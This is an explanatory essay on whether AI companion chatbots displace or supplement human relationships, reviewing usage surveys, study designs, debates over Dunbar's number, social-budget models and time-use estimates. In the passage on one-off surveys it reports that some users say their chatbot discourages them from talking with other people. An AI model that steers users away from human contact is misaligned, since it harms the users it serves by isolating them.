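# Do AI companions displace or supplement human relationships?

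## What does it mean to say that AI companions displace or supplement human relationships?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some chatbots are built for this purpose. Replika and Character.AI have tens of millions of users each, and Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in 2014, has chatted with more than 660 million people, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025). The term also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them for company, which is now more common than using a purpose-built companion. People have limited time, attention, memory and emotional energy for relationships, which together can be called their social capacity. The dispute is over whether companions use up some of this capacity, leaving less for other people, or add to it.

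Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave a well-known version of the hopeful view in a spring 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15". He thought AI would "probably not" replace in-person connection, which is better when people can have it, but said that many have less of it than they would like. On this view, a companion provides connection that people lack without displacing their existing friendships.

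Zuckerberg's numbers are shaky. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* matched the "three friends" figure to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 report, apparently the same one, in which nearly half of Americans said they had three or fewer friends, which would leave more than half with four or more. His argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, as long as many people want more company than they have. But it also requires that people who fill the gap with a chatbot keep seeing their friends and looking for new ones, and he offered no evidence of that. He also remarked that at some point people feel too busy to deal with anyone else, and that limit is what worries those who think companions displace relationships.

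James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, said in remarks carried by Fox News that a generation is "replacing human connection with machines". *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the concerns in the research literature, that intimacy on demand crowds out time with people. Justin McLeod, head of the dating app Hinge, told Fortune (2025) much the same, though he also has a product to sell. Cathy Fang, an MIT researcher who studies chatbot use, told AI Frontiers that gamers and social media users are at least dealing with other people through the platform, whereas a chatbot user is "in your own little bubble". In a June 2026 Pew survey, reported in *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), 39% of Americans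 said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help.

### How many people use AI this way

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as use. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey in May 2026, puts the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet. That includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven things: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, talking about feelings, roleplay, or romantic chat. Including entertainment makes the definition broad, and 66% of those who qualified had used AI for it. Only 20% of those who qualified had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of internet-using adults.

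Those smaller figures are close to what Pew Research Center found in February 2026. In its *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a much higher share, 35%, had tried a "companion app" at least once, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Some of those people may well have been thinking of ChatGPT. Among Elon's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

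Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial in spring 2025. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General assistants again dominated, with 68% naming one and 5% naming a product designed for companionship. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but the researchers recruited it through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, who may be keener on AI than other British adults. The gap between any use and daily use matters because someone who tried a companion twice last year can hardly have given up much time for it.

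Most young people who use AI companions also have a close friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if every respondent without such a friendship used a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

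### Three answers, all of them about cause

Companion use displaces human relationships if it causes a person to have less human contact, or worse human relationships, than they would have had without it. It supplements them if it adds support and leaves human contact unchanged. A third possibility is stimulation, where companion use causes a person to have more or better human contact. Eugenia Kuyda, then Replika's chief executive, described this as a goal, saying in remarks cited by AI Frontiers that a companion should "help you connect with other people in your life". Zuckerberg said that many people use Meta AI to prepare for a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss, which would be stimulation if the conversation went better as a result.

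Each definition compares a person's life with the life they would have had without the companion. Nobody can observe that second life, and comparing the person's life before and after they took up the companion is a poor substitute. A student might see friends for 10 hours a week at school and 15 at university, but would have seen them for 18 if she hadn't spent her evenings with a chatbot. The companion displaced three hours of contact even though her total rose. A before-and-after comparison can just as easily suggest displacement where there was none, because time with friends was falling before ChatGPT existed. AI Frontiers cites a University of Rochester study in which the average American's time with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, though 2020 was a pandemic year. Someone whose social life was already shrinking when they took up a companion might see friends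 less afterwards even if the companion had no effect.

More than one of these answers can also be true at once. A man who talks through his grievances with a chatbot may see his sister less and quarrel with her less, which is displacement of their time together but stimulation in the quality of their relationship. Effects may also differ between people, so the average could show no change even if one group lost contact and another gained it. And if a companion neither adds support nor changes contact, none of the three terms applies.

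For time, the size of the effect has a simple measure, the displacement ratio:

displacement ratio = (minutes of human contact without the companion − minutes with it) ÷ minutes spent with the companion

If someone uses a companion for 60 minutes a day and as a result spends 15 fewer minutes with people, the ratio of lost time with people to companion time is 15/60, or 0.25. The other 45 minutes came from other activities, perhaps television or sleep. A ratio of 0 means companion use did not change time with people, and a negative ratio means it led to more. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if a half-hour chat leads someone to stay home and skip a three-hour dinner with friends.

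A ratio is a poor guide to harm unless we know how much contact the person had to begin with. Losing 15 minutes a day is a small loss for someone who spends four hours a day with family, but it is three quarters of the total for someone who spends 20 minutes a day with friends, the 2020 average. The ratio also counts a minute with a spouse the same as a minute with a colleague in the lift.

### Loneliness, contact, relationships and well-being

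Much of the debate about AI companions conflates four outcomes that can change independently. Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants. Amount of contact is how many people someone interacts with and for how many hours. Relationship quality is how close, trusting and useful in a crisis a person's relationships are. Well-being is how their life is going overall, including mood, anxiety and satisfaction.

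A companion can reduce loneliness while also reducing time with friends, as in this invented case. Ines is 34 and has just moved to a new city. Without a companion, she would spend five hours a week with friends, would like to spend ten, and would rate her loneliness at 7 out of 10. Instead, she talks every night for an hour to a chatbot that remembers her day and asks about it, and her loneliness drops to 4. She also stops going to a weekly quiz she never much enjoyed, and her time with friends falls to three and a quarter hours. She loses 105 minutes a week with friends for 420 minutes of chatbot use, a ratio of 0.25. She tells an old friend about only a few of the bad days she would otherwise have shared, so they are a little less close. Her well-being could rise or fall, because her evenings are calmer but she might have met someone at the quiz whom she could call when she is ill.

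Ines would count as a success in a study that measured only loneliness, and as someone harmed in a study that measured only hours. Zuckerberg's case is mostly about loneliness and Steyer's is mostly about hours, so both could be right about her.

Kirk and colleagues used four separate questionnaires to measure loneliness, social connectedness, depression and anxiety, and general well-being. In their statistical analysis, the questionnaire items fell into two clusters, emotional health and social health. The correlation between the clusters was 0.39 (1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated), so the two are related but far from interchangeable. None of the questionnaires measures minutes spent with other people, so they can't be used to calculate a displacement ratio.

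### What each kind of study can show

A one-off survey can show how companion users differ from other people, but not why. The Gallup survey found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected their social lives, or something else caused both. In Elon's survey, Rainie and Husser (2026) found a similar pattern, with 29% of the least sociable companion users having turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable. One would expect this result if companions made people withdraw, but also if withdrawn people liked companions. Elon also asked users directly, and 6% said that their chatbot at times discourages them from talking with other people. Such answers are of limited help, because few people can say how they would have spent the past year without the chatbot.

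Repeated surveys collect answers from the same people weeks or months apart, so researchers can see which changes came first. If people who start using a companion in January see less of their friends by June, after adjusting for how much they saw them in January, the evidence for displacement is stronger. It still isn't conclusive, because a divorce in March could cause both heavier companion use and less time with friends. A major strength of these surveys is that they follow people who chose their own companion and how much to use it, for as long as the researchers can afford.

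A trial can address confounders such as divorce by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is an effect of the assignment. This holds only for what the trial randomises. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Everyone in the main trial talked to some chatbot, for five to ten minutes each weekday over four weeks. To compare a month of use with a single conversation, they used a separate study, and they treat that comparison as non-causal because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. A similar problem arises when participants choose how much to use a chatbot. In the OpenAI and MIT trial that AI Frontiers describes, 981 people had to use ChatGPT for at least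 five minutes a day and could use it for longer. Any link between longer use and loneliness in such a trial is open to the same doubts as a link found in a survey.

Deactivation experiments randomly assign some existing users of a technology to give it up for a time. They test people's actual habits at their usual level of use, and come closest to showing life without the companion. But stopping may not undo the effects of starting. If Ines gives up her chatbot for two weeks, she gets seven hours a week back, but the people at the quiz have found another teammate. The first days may also be unpleasant simply because participants have lost a habit, and users who cannot face quitting will not sign up.

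Trials usually report their results as standardised effect sizes, because a point on a loneliness questionnaire is hard to interpret by itself. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores vary from person to person. Suppose the comparison group's loneliness scores average 50 with an SD of 10. If people with a companion end up averaging 48, the effect is −0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a companion is then less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

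Many effects in this field are smaller still. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters finished 0.06 SD lower on emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.11 to −0.01. This interval rules out a large average effect in either direction, though a few people could still have changed a great deal.

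## Is human social capacity limited, and by what?

People who worry that AI companions leave us with less for each other are assuming that social capacity is limited. Robin Dunbar, a British evolutionary psychologist, made the best-known case for a limit, which he put at about 150 relationships. People now use "Dunbar's number" for three separate claims. The number claim is that people can keep up only so many relationships at once, and that this limit is about the same for everyone. The budget claim is that people have limited time and attention to spread across their relationships, however many they have. The brain claim is that the size of the human brain sets the limit. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the question about companions depends only on the budget claim.

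### From monkey brains to 150 people

Biologists have long disagreed about why primates have unusually large brains. Some point to the difficulty of finding food, others to the difficulty of living in a group. In 1992, Dunbar compared the two explanations in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*. He found that primates with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, relative to the rest of the brain lived in larger groups. The ecological variables he tested did not correlate with relative neocortex size. This work began the social brain hypothesis, the claim that the mental demands of social life drove the growth of primate brains and that brain size in turn limits group size.

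Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, explained how such a limit could work. Monkeys and apes hold their groups together by grooming each other, and each animal relies on a few close allies to protect it from harassment by the rest. Harassment grows with the size of the group, so animals in larger groups spend more time grooming their allies. They also have to keep track of more relationships, which keep changing. A group that outgrows its members' ability to keep track of these relationships becomes unstable and splits. Over many generations, a species that needs larger groups evolves a larger neocortex. But a living animal can't enlarge its neocortex to suit a larger group, so Dunbar thought he could predict a species' group size from its neocortex.

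He had data for 36 genera, which are sets of closely related species. The line that fitted them best was:

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log CR

Here N is the average group size and CR is the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in group size between genera. Dunbar used a volume of 1,251.8 cubic centimetres for the human brain and 1,006.5 for the neocortex. That leaves 245.3 for the rest, so the human ratio is 1,006.5 ÷ 245.3, or 4.1. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613. Multiplying this by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.17, the logarithm of 148, which is the predicted group size for humans.

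Doubling the neocortex ratio in Dunbar's equation multiplies the predicted group size by more than ten. The human figure of 148 is therefore fragile, because the human ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate. For the highest ratio among the other primates, the equation predicts a group of fewer than 40, so 148 is far beyond anything in the data. Dunbar acknowledged that statisticians frown on this kind of extrapolation and called his purpose exploratory. His 95% confidence interval ran from 100 to 231, and other measures of brain size gave predictions from 108 to 249.

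To test the prediction, Dunbar looked for census figures from hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Their groupings came in three sizes: overnight camps of 30 to 50 people, villages or clans of 100 to 200, and tribes of 500 to 2,500. The middle level averaged 148.4 people in the nine societies with accurate counts for it. That is very close to the prediction, but Dunbar had asked only whether any of the three levels matched. A prediction of 40 would have matched the overnight camps, which averaged about 38, just as well.

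### Circles of closeness

Dunbar and others later reported that the 150 relationships fall into nested circles of closeness, called personal network layers. The average person has about 5 people in the innermost circle, 15 in the second, 50 in the third and 150 in the fourth. Each circle includes the people in the smaller ones and is roughly three times the size of the one inside it.

Average social network sizes near 150 appear in many kinds of records. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists Christmas card lists (153.5 people), American wedding guest lists (143.7), British Facebook users (169 friends) and email networks (250 contacts), among others. The overall average is about 154, but the individual averages range from 78 to 250, and sending someone a Christmas card doesn't indicate the same kind of relationship as sending them an email.

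The list also includes a European phone network with 26,680 users and an average of 134 contacts. The main sample in *Calling Dunbar's Numbers* (MacCarron, Kaski and Dunbar, 2016) has the same number of users. It was drawn from a year of call records from 2007 for about six million customers of one company. The researchers counted a contact only if calls had gone both ways. They then kept only customers with at least 100 contacts, fewer than one in 200, reasoning that the others probably used their phones for just part of their social lives.

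An algorithm sorted each person's contacts into clusters by how often the person called them. It most often found four clusters, with cumulative sizes of about 4, 11, 30 and 129. These sizes resemble 5, 15, 50 and 150, but only 27% of people had four clusters, and a different algorithm most often found two. The outermost figure is also high largely because this analysis included only people with at least 100 contacts, so the average had to be at least 100. Among the 301,190 people with 50 to 100 contacts, the outermost layer was only 64, while the inner ones were still about 4 and 12. The study therefore supports the idea that people concentrate on a handful of others and call many more only occasionally, but it can't show that the total is 150.

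Evidence from Twitter is similarly mixed. Gonçalves, Perra and Vespignani (2011), in *Modeling Users' Activity on Twitter Networks*, studied 1.7 million users over six months and concluded that people can maintain at most 100 to 200 stable relationships there. The average number of replies per friend rose with a user's number of friends until it reached a peak, which *Testing Propositions Derived from Twitter Studies* puts at around 80 friends in the original work and about 87 in a new sample. The number of different people whom users mention levelled off at 35 to 40 in earlier research and at 71 in the new sample. People do seem to give each friend less attention beyond some point, but where that point lies depends on what one counts.

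### The case against 150

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, re-ran the primate analysis with larger datasets and newer methods. Closely related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so treating each one as independent evidence can exaggerate how much evidence there is. The researchers used two methods that adjust for this. Bayesian models predicted an average human group of 69 to 109, and generalised least squares predicted 16 to 42. These estimates were very uncertain. In the model they thought best matched Dunbar's original hypothesis, the estimate was 69, with a 95% interval of 4 to 292.

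Lindenfors and his colleagues also objected that people treat 150 as a maximum when the regression predicts an average. Dunbar used averages because primate groups at their largest are close to breaking up. But they argued that anyone who wants an upper limit from this kind of analysis should use the top of the confidence interval, which was well above 150 in nearly all their models.

Other critics dispute why primates evolved large brains. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham, 2017) found that, after adjusting for body size and ancestry, fruit-eating primates had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, while group size did not predict brain size. One possible reason is that fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it takes more memory and planning. This is a serious problem for the social brain hypothesis as an account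 of evolution, but less so for the idea of a mental limit on relationships, because a brain that grew large for finding fruit could still have a limited capacity for keeping track of friends. But if group size didn't shape the brain, there is little reason to expect brain size to predict that limit.

People also have ways of managing large groups that monkeys lack. Kinship terms are one example, since two near-strangers can know how to treat each other from a term such as "cousin". In *Dunbar's number*, De Ruiter, Weston and Lyon (2011) compared group sizes and kinship terms across cultures and argued that the neocortex can't have such a dominant role in explaining how humans form and run groups.

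Direct counts of personal networks also differ from Dunbar's predicted number. MacCarron and colleagues acknowledge that Peter Killworth, Christopher McCarty and their colleagues, using other methods, put the average American's network at around 290 people, nearly double the prediction.

### Dunbar's replies

In The Conversation's *Dunbar's number*, Dunbar says that his number covers quality relationships and leaves out acquaintances. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that beyond 150, friendships become "one-way", according to Deseret News (2025). He is right that any count depends on what qualifies as a relationship, but this makes the number hard to test, since one can dismiss any larger count as including acquaintances. Even so, the outer layer isn't very intimate. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described it to participants as people they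 don't talk to regularly but would stop to chat with if they ran into them.

Dunbar replied that his critics had used the wrong kind of regression. Ordinary least squares, the usual method, assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis, here brain size, contains no error. Error in that variable makes the line too flat and the prediction for a large brain too low. Dunbar prefers reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both variables. On the same data, he wrote, ordinary least squares predicts a group size of 71 and his method predicts 158.

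The critics answered, in The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar’s number*, that they had reached the same conclusion with other methods and that Dunbar's preferred one over-corrects. The slope of a reduced major axis line is the spread of one variable divided by the spread of the other. The line can therefore be steep even when the two variables have little to do with each other. When the critics tried this method on their own data, it predicted 290 for all primates and 404 for monkeys and apes alone. They didn't propose either figure as a new limit, and the match with the 290 from American networks is a coincidence. The published predictions now differ by a factor of more than 20:

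| Source | Method | Predicted human group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunbar | Reduced major axis, neocortex ratio | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex and rest of brain | 69 | 4–292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Bayesian, neocortex ratio | 109 | 5–520 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Generalised least squares, neocortex and rest of brain | 16 | 2–128 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues | Generalised least squares, neocortex ratio | 42 | 5–336 |
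| Dunbar in The Conversation | Reduced major axis | 158 | Not given |
| The critics in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| The critics in The Conversation | Reduced major axis, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

Dunbar still defends the link between group size and the neocortex. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), he called it "extremely robust" and said that it also holds in bats, whales, birds and other animals. More recently, in *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, he sorted primates into four "grades" with average group sizes of about 3, 9, 17 and 35. He rejects adjusting for ancestry, partly because some 30 earlier tests gave the same results with and without the adjustment, and partly because it obscures the grades.

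But his own results depend heavily on the method. Under ordinary regression, relative neocortex size explained less than 10% of the variation in group size between species. He also formed the grades by clustering species according to their distance from his regression line. That distance depends partly on group size, so the grades were likely to differ in group size whether or not brain size is related to it.

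AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (July 2026) describes Dunbar's latest work. He reanalyzed a dataset from 1999 and found that in some primate lineages, including ours, brain size lagged behind body size, then caught up and in some cases overshot. He thinks this fits the idea that primates formed large groups for protection from predators, and that these groups required larger brains. The finding is relevant to why brains grew, but it doesn't establish how many relationships a living person can keep.

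Brain scans are more relevant to living people. In his 2021 reply, Dunbar cited more than a dozen studies in which humans and monkeys with larger social networks had a larger default mode network, a circuit that he says manages social relationships. These studies compare individuals within a species, so the objections to comparing species don't apply. But a busy social life might also change the brain. Jérôme Sallet and colleagues reached that conclusion about monkeys in *Social network size affects neural circuits in macaques* (2011).

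### Evidence for a limited budget

Time for socializing is finite, whether or not the brain also limits social capacity. It is an open question whether people run short of that time in practice, so that more time with one person means less with another.

*Time as a limited resource* (Miritello, Moro and colleagues, 2013) looked for signs that time limits social capacity in 9 billion calls among 20 million customers of a European phone company over 11 months. Customers with more contacts spent more total time on the phone, but this levelled off among those with very large networks. The average time per contact rose at first, peaked somewhere between 10 and 40 contacts, and then fell. Randomly shuffling the call times across the network removed the peak, and total time then rose in proportion to the number of contacts. The median customer had 62 contacts, so most customers were past the peak.

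Up to the peak, people with more contacts also gave each one more time, so a shortage of time probably wasn't what limited people with few contacts. The study compared different people, so it can't show what happens when one person's network grows. It also left out face-to-face contact and calls to other companies' customers, and the cost of calls may explain part of the levelling-off.

In *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012) tracked the calls of 24 British students for 18 months, from the last year of school into university or work. For each six-month period, they ranked each student's contacts by number of calls and calculated each rank's share of the calls. On average, women made 25% of their calls to their top contact and 48% to their top three, while men made 20% and 40%.

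The people in these ranks changed a great deal. On average, only 22% of the people a student called in either of the first two periods were called in both. But each student divided their calls in a fairly stable way. Students who gave an unusually large share of their calls to one or two favourites tended to keep doing so, even when the favourites changed. On average, a student's pattern was closer to their own pattern in the next period than to the patterns of 82% of the other students.

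The researchers concluded that people can't keep adding close contacts and must downgrade or drop someone to make room. That is plausible, but each contact's share of calls alone can't establish it, because the shares add up to 100% however many calls a student makes. A student who doubled her calls and divided them among her contacts in the same proportions would show the same pattern. The students also received a phone contract with 500 free minutes a month, which may itself have limited how much they called.

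Counting active contacts avoids the problem with shares. *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction* (Miritello, Lara and colleagues, 2013) used 19 months of phone records covering about 20 million people and focused on the middle seven months. It counted a tie as new if the pair had not spoken in the six months before this window, and as lost if they did not speak in the six months after it. On average, people gained about eight ties and lost about eight, and most people's number of active ties barely changed. Both the number of active ties and the turnover varied widely between people. The most settled group kept about 90% of their initial contacts, while the most exploratory kept 52%.

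This is good evidence that each person tends to have a steady number of active contacts, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have more. Phone records would look the same for someone who couldn't maintain another friendship and someone who didn't want one.

A better test would change how much social time people have and see what they do with it. The Covid lockdowns came close. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Isolation, Digital Connection*, followed 1,286 regular Twitter users for seven years. In the year from March 2020, the number of people these users actively interacted with on the platform rose sharply. The outer circles grew most, while the innermost ones stayed the same size. The next year, as restrictions eased, the total fell for the only time in the study. The researchers interpreted this as social capacity moving online and then back again.

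Their interpretation is consistent with the budget claim, but they didn't measure offline contact, and their users were unusually sociable on Twitter. Lockdown also freed up time that people would have spent commuting, so the extra hours may not have come from time with friends. In addition, people lost offline contact first and then made up for it online, whereas companions would displace relationships only if time online caused the loss of offline contact.

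Attention and emotional energy are harder to measure than time. Saramäki and colleagues suggest that limits on all three could produce the calling patterns they found, but say these limits may be hard to separate. Li and colleagues asked 906 adults how they divide their energy across their relationships. On average, people reported giving 58% to their closest five, 25% to the next ten and 17% to the remaining 135, or nearly 12% to each of the closest five and about 0.1% to each of the outer 135. Individual answers varied widely. The researchers had told participants about the layers beforehand, and the answers had to add up to 100%, so the survey shows how people think they divide their energy, but not whether the total has a limit.

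### What the question about companions needs

The brain claim is the least supported. There may well be mental limits on how many people someone can keep track of, but we can't infer them from primate brains. The claim that a single number applies to everyone fails because estimates of the total vary too much with the method and the definition. A weaker version is better supported: each person keeps a fairly steady number of active contacts and gives most of their time to a few of them.

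The critiques don't refute the budget claim, since none of them depends on people having unlimited time. But although the length of the day is fixed, people can make more time for relationships by watching less television or sleeping less. Whether attention and emotional energy work the same way is much less certain.

Companions could displace relationships even if the other two claims were false. If a person could have any number of friends, an hour a night with a chatbot would still be an hour she couldn't spend on the phone to her sister. If Dunbar were exactly right and the chatbot took one of her 150 places by pushing out someone from the outer layer, she would lose a person who received about 0.1% of her energy, which few people would worry about. It isn't clear that a chatbot would take a place, though. In Dunbar's theory, group life is demanding because animals have to keep track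 of shifting relationships, and a chatbot has no alliances or quarrels with her friends.

The budget claim implies that the hour she spends with the chatbot replaces some other activity, but not necessarily time with other people. Without the chatbot, she might have called her sister or watched television alone.

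## By what routes could a companion reduce or increase human contact?

Friendship takes more than the time two friends spend together. Friends have to arrange to meet, travel, listen to each other's bad news, remember details of each other's lives and help each other move house. A chatbot takes time and attention during a conversation, but little else. It is available at 3 a.m., and users don't have to apologize if they disappear for a month.

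Maintaining a relationship with a companion may therefore take far fewer personal resources than maintaining a friendship. How many human relationships the companion displaces depends on which of these resources people are short of. A companion could also change human contact in ways unrelated to such shortages, for instance by making someone less lonely or less shy.

### A fixed budget for ties

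Jiménez-Martín, Tamarit and colleagues (2018), in *A null model for Dunbar's circles*, turned the idea of a limited social budget into a mathematical model. Every tie in a given layer of closeness has the same cost, and closer layers cost more. Tamarit, Cuesta and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive resource allocation determines the organization of personal networks*, developed a similar model and tested it on five communities. A person has L ties and a budget S. If layer k holds ℓₖ ties that cost sₖ each, then:

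ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … = L

s₁ℓ₁ + s₂ℓ₂ + … = S

Many arrangements of ties fit a given number of ties, L, and total budget, S. The model averages over all these arrangements and assumes nothing else about the person. When L is large relative to S, arrangements with a few ties that use a lot of the budget and many that use little far outnumber the rest, so the outer layers are larger. If the amount each tie uses falls by one unit from each layer to the next, each layer is larger than the one inside it by the same factor, e^μ, where μ depends only on the average budget per tie, S/L. This reproduces the steady growth of Dunbar's layers.

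Tamarit and colleagues use a typical network of 5, 10, 35 and 100 ties, from the closest layer outwards. With costs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it uses up 20 + 30 + 70 + 100 = 220 units. Now suppose this person takes up a companion and becomes as attached to it as to a closest friend. At full cost it takes 4 units, and at a quarter of that it takes 1. The human ties lost depend on where the person economises:

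| How the person makes room | AI tie at full cost (4 units) | AI tie at a quarter (1 unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up closest friends | 1 friend | A quarter of a friend |
| Gives up outermost acquaintances | 4 acquaintances | 1 acquaintance |
| Keeps all 150 people but lets ties weaken | Closest layer shrinks by about 0.5 | Closest layer shrinks by about 0.1 |

The last row comes from solving the model again with 216 or 219 units left for the same 150 people. When the companion takes a quarter as many units, the loss is hard to notice, because moving one close friend down a single layer would free enough units to cover it.

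These numbers depend heavily on how much of a person's limited resources each relationship takes, which nobody has measured. Jiménez-Martín and colleagues based their values on a survey in which 84 students rated their closeness to each other from 0 to 5, and they acknowledge that the model doesn't identify what those resources are. Using time as the measure would make the gap between close and distant relationships much larger. According to *Beyond Dunbar circles* (Tamarit, Sánchez and Cuesta, 2022), people give about 40% of their social time to the closest circle, 20% to the next and 40% to everyone else. That is 8% for each of the closest five people and about 0.3% for each of the outer 135. A companion that took as much time as one of the closest five would therefore use up the time given to 27 outer acquaintances, and one that took a quarter as much would use up the time given to about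 seven.

The model is more hopeful for people with few ties. No tie can take more than 4 units, so someone with fewer than 55 contacts can't use all 220, even if all of them are closest friends. A person with 20 contacts would have at least 140 units to spare, so a companion needn't displace anyone. Tamarit and colleagues found that people in small communities tend to have more close ties than distant ones, as the model predicts. This was true of 96% of the 25 Bulgarian immigrants sampled in one Spanish town. But the researchers asked each immigrant to name only 30 people, and people tend to name their closest contacts first. An isolated person may also have less energy for relationships than the model assumes.

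A deeper problem is that the researchers estimated each person's budget from the ties that person already had. A good fit therefore shows that networks have the shape a budget would produce, but not that adding a tie weakens another. Tamarit and colleagues also predict that technology that makes ties easier to maintain will give people larger networks of weaker ties, yet *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* notes that social media seems to have had little effect on network size.

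Researchers could test whether chatbots replace human confidants by asking new users to list everyone they confide in, chatbots included, and asking again six months later. No published network study seems to have done this. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) comes closest. It reports that Character.AI users felt at ease discussing private matters with an average of close to two chatbots. But the researchers combined that number with other measures into a score for intensity of chatbot use and measured human networks separately, so the results can't show whether a chatbot took anyone's place. The question matters because a third of the companion users in Elon University's 2026 survey consider their bot a friend (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

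### What a romance costs

Research on romance gives a rough estimate of how many other ties one very demanding relationship displaces. Burton-Chellew and Dunbar (2015), in *Romance and reproduction are socially costly*, surveyed 540 people online about whom they could call on for help. People in a romantic relationship had smaller support networks on average, even counting the partner. In remarks carried by TIME's *Science Says*, Dunbar said that people typically have five others in their closest circle, but those with a partner have four, including the partner. By that count, a new romance displaces about two older ties. The losses were split equally between relatives and others, and occurred mainly among people under 36.

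The survey compared people with and without partners, so it can't show that romance caused the difference. People with fewer confidants may be keener to find a partner. Dunbar's explanation, in TIME's *Research shows that on average whenever you gain a lover*, was that people focus so much on their partner that they stop seeing their friends, and those friendships then quickly become less close.

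If he is right, an AI romance could also shrink a person's social network, because a chatbot can hold someone's attention for hours. But a human partner also comes with a shared home, in-laws and perhaps children, and Burton-Chellew and Dunbar found that having children was associated with a further reduction in the network. If those commitments account for most of the reduction, an AI romance should have a much smaller effect. A partner may also give so much support that people need others less, and a chatbot could have some of the same effect without taking much time.

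About 9% of the respondents (roughly 49 of 540) had an "extra" romantic partner they could call on, and their networks were no smaller than those of people with one partner. This suggests that romances don't all displace the same number of friends, and that an AI lover might displace few of a married user's friends. The evidence is weak, though, because the group was small and an extra partner may get far less attention than a main one. Two lost friends is best treated as a high estimate for an AI romance until someone counts users' confidants before and after such a romance begins.

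### Where the minutes come from

A companion could reduce human contact by taking time from socialising, which is easier to measure than a change in closeness. In 2025, the average American aged 15 or over spent 5.16 hours a day on leisure and sport, including 2.61 hours watching television and 0.58 hours (35 minutes) socialising, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). If companion use takes time from every kind of leisure in proportion, 11% of that time (0.58 ÷ 5.16) would come from socialising, a displacement ratio of 0.11.

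Estimates of companion use vary widely. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, says its users average 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Apptopia's *Character.AI and ChatGPT are taking share of screen* (2025) puts the average at almost two and a half hours. In South Korea, Financial News (2026) reports that users of the character app PolyBuzz spend 13.5 hours a month on it, or 27 minutes a day, compared with 2.3 hours a month for ChatGPT users.

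There is also reason to doubt that the minutes come from leisure in proportion. Wallsten (2013), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, used earlier rounds of the same American survey and found that each extra minute of online leisure went with 0.05 fewer minutes of socialising offline. Other leisure fell by only 0.29 minutes in total, about half of it television, while work fell by 0.27 and sleep by 0.12. These are correlations, and chatting with a companion may not resemble browsing the web in the 2000s, but they suggest a lower ratio:

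| Companion use | Minutes a day | Socialising lost at 0.11 | Socialising lost at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (Apptopia) | about 150 | 17 | 7.5 |
| Character.AI (Anand) | 80 | 9 | 4 |
| PolyBuzz, South Korea | 27 | 3 | 1.4 |
| ChatGPT, South Korea | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Nine minutes a day is a quarter of the average American's socialising. Only 30% of Americans socialise on a given day, and those who do spend almost two hours on it, so people may lose the time by skipping whole occasions. Losing nine minutes a day is equivalent to skipping one such occasion every 13 days.

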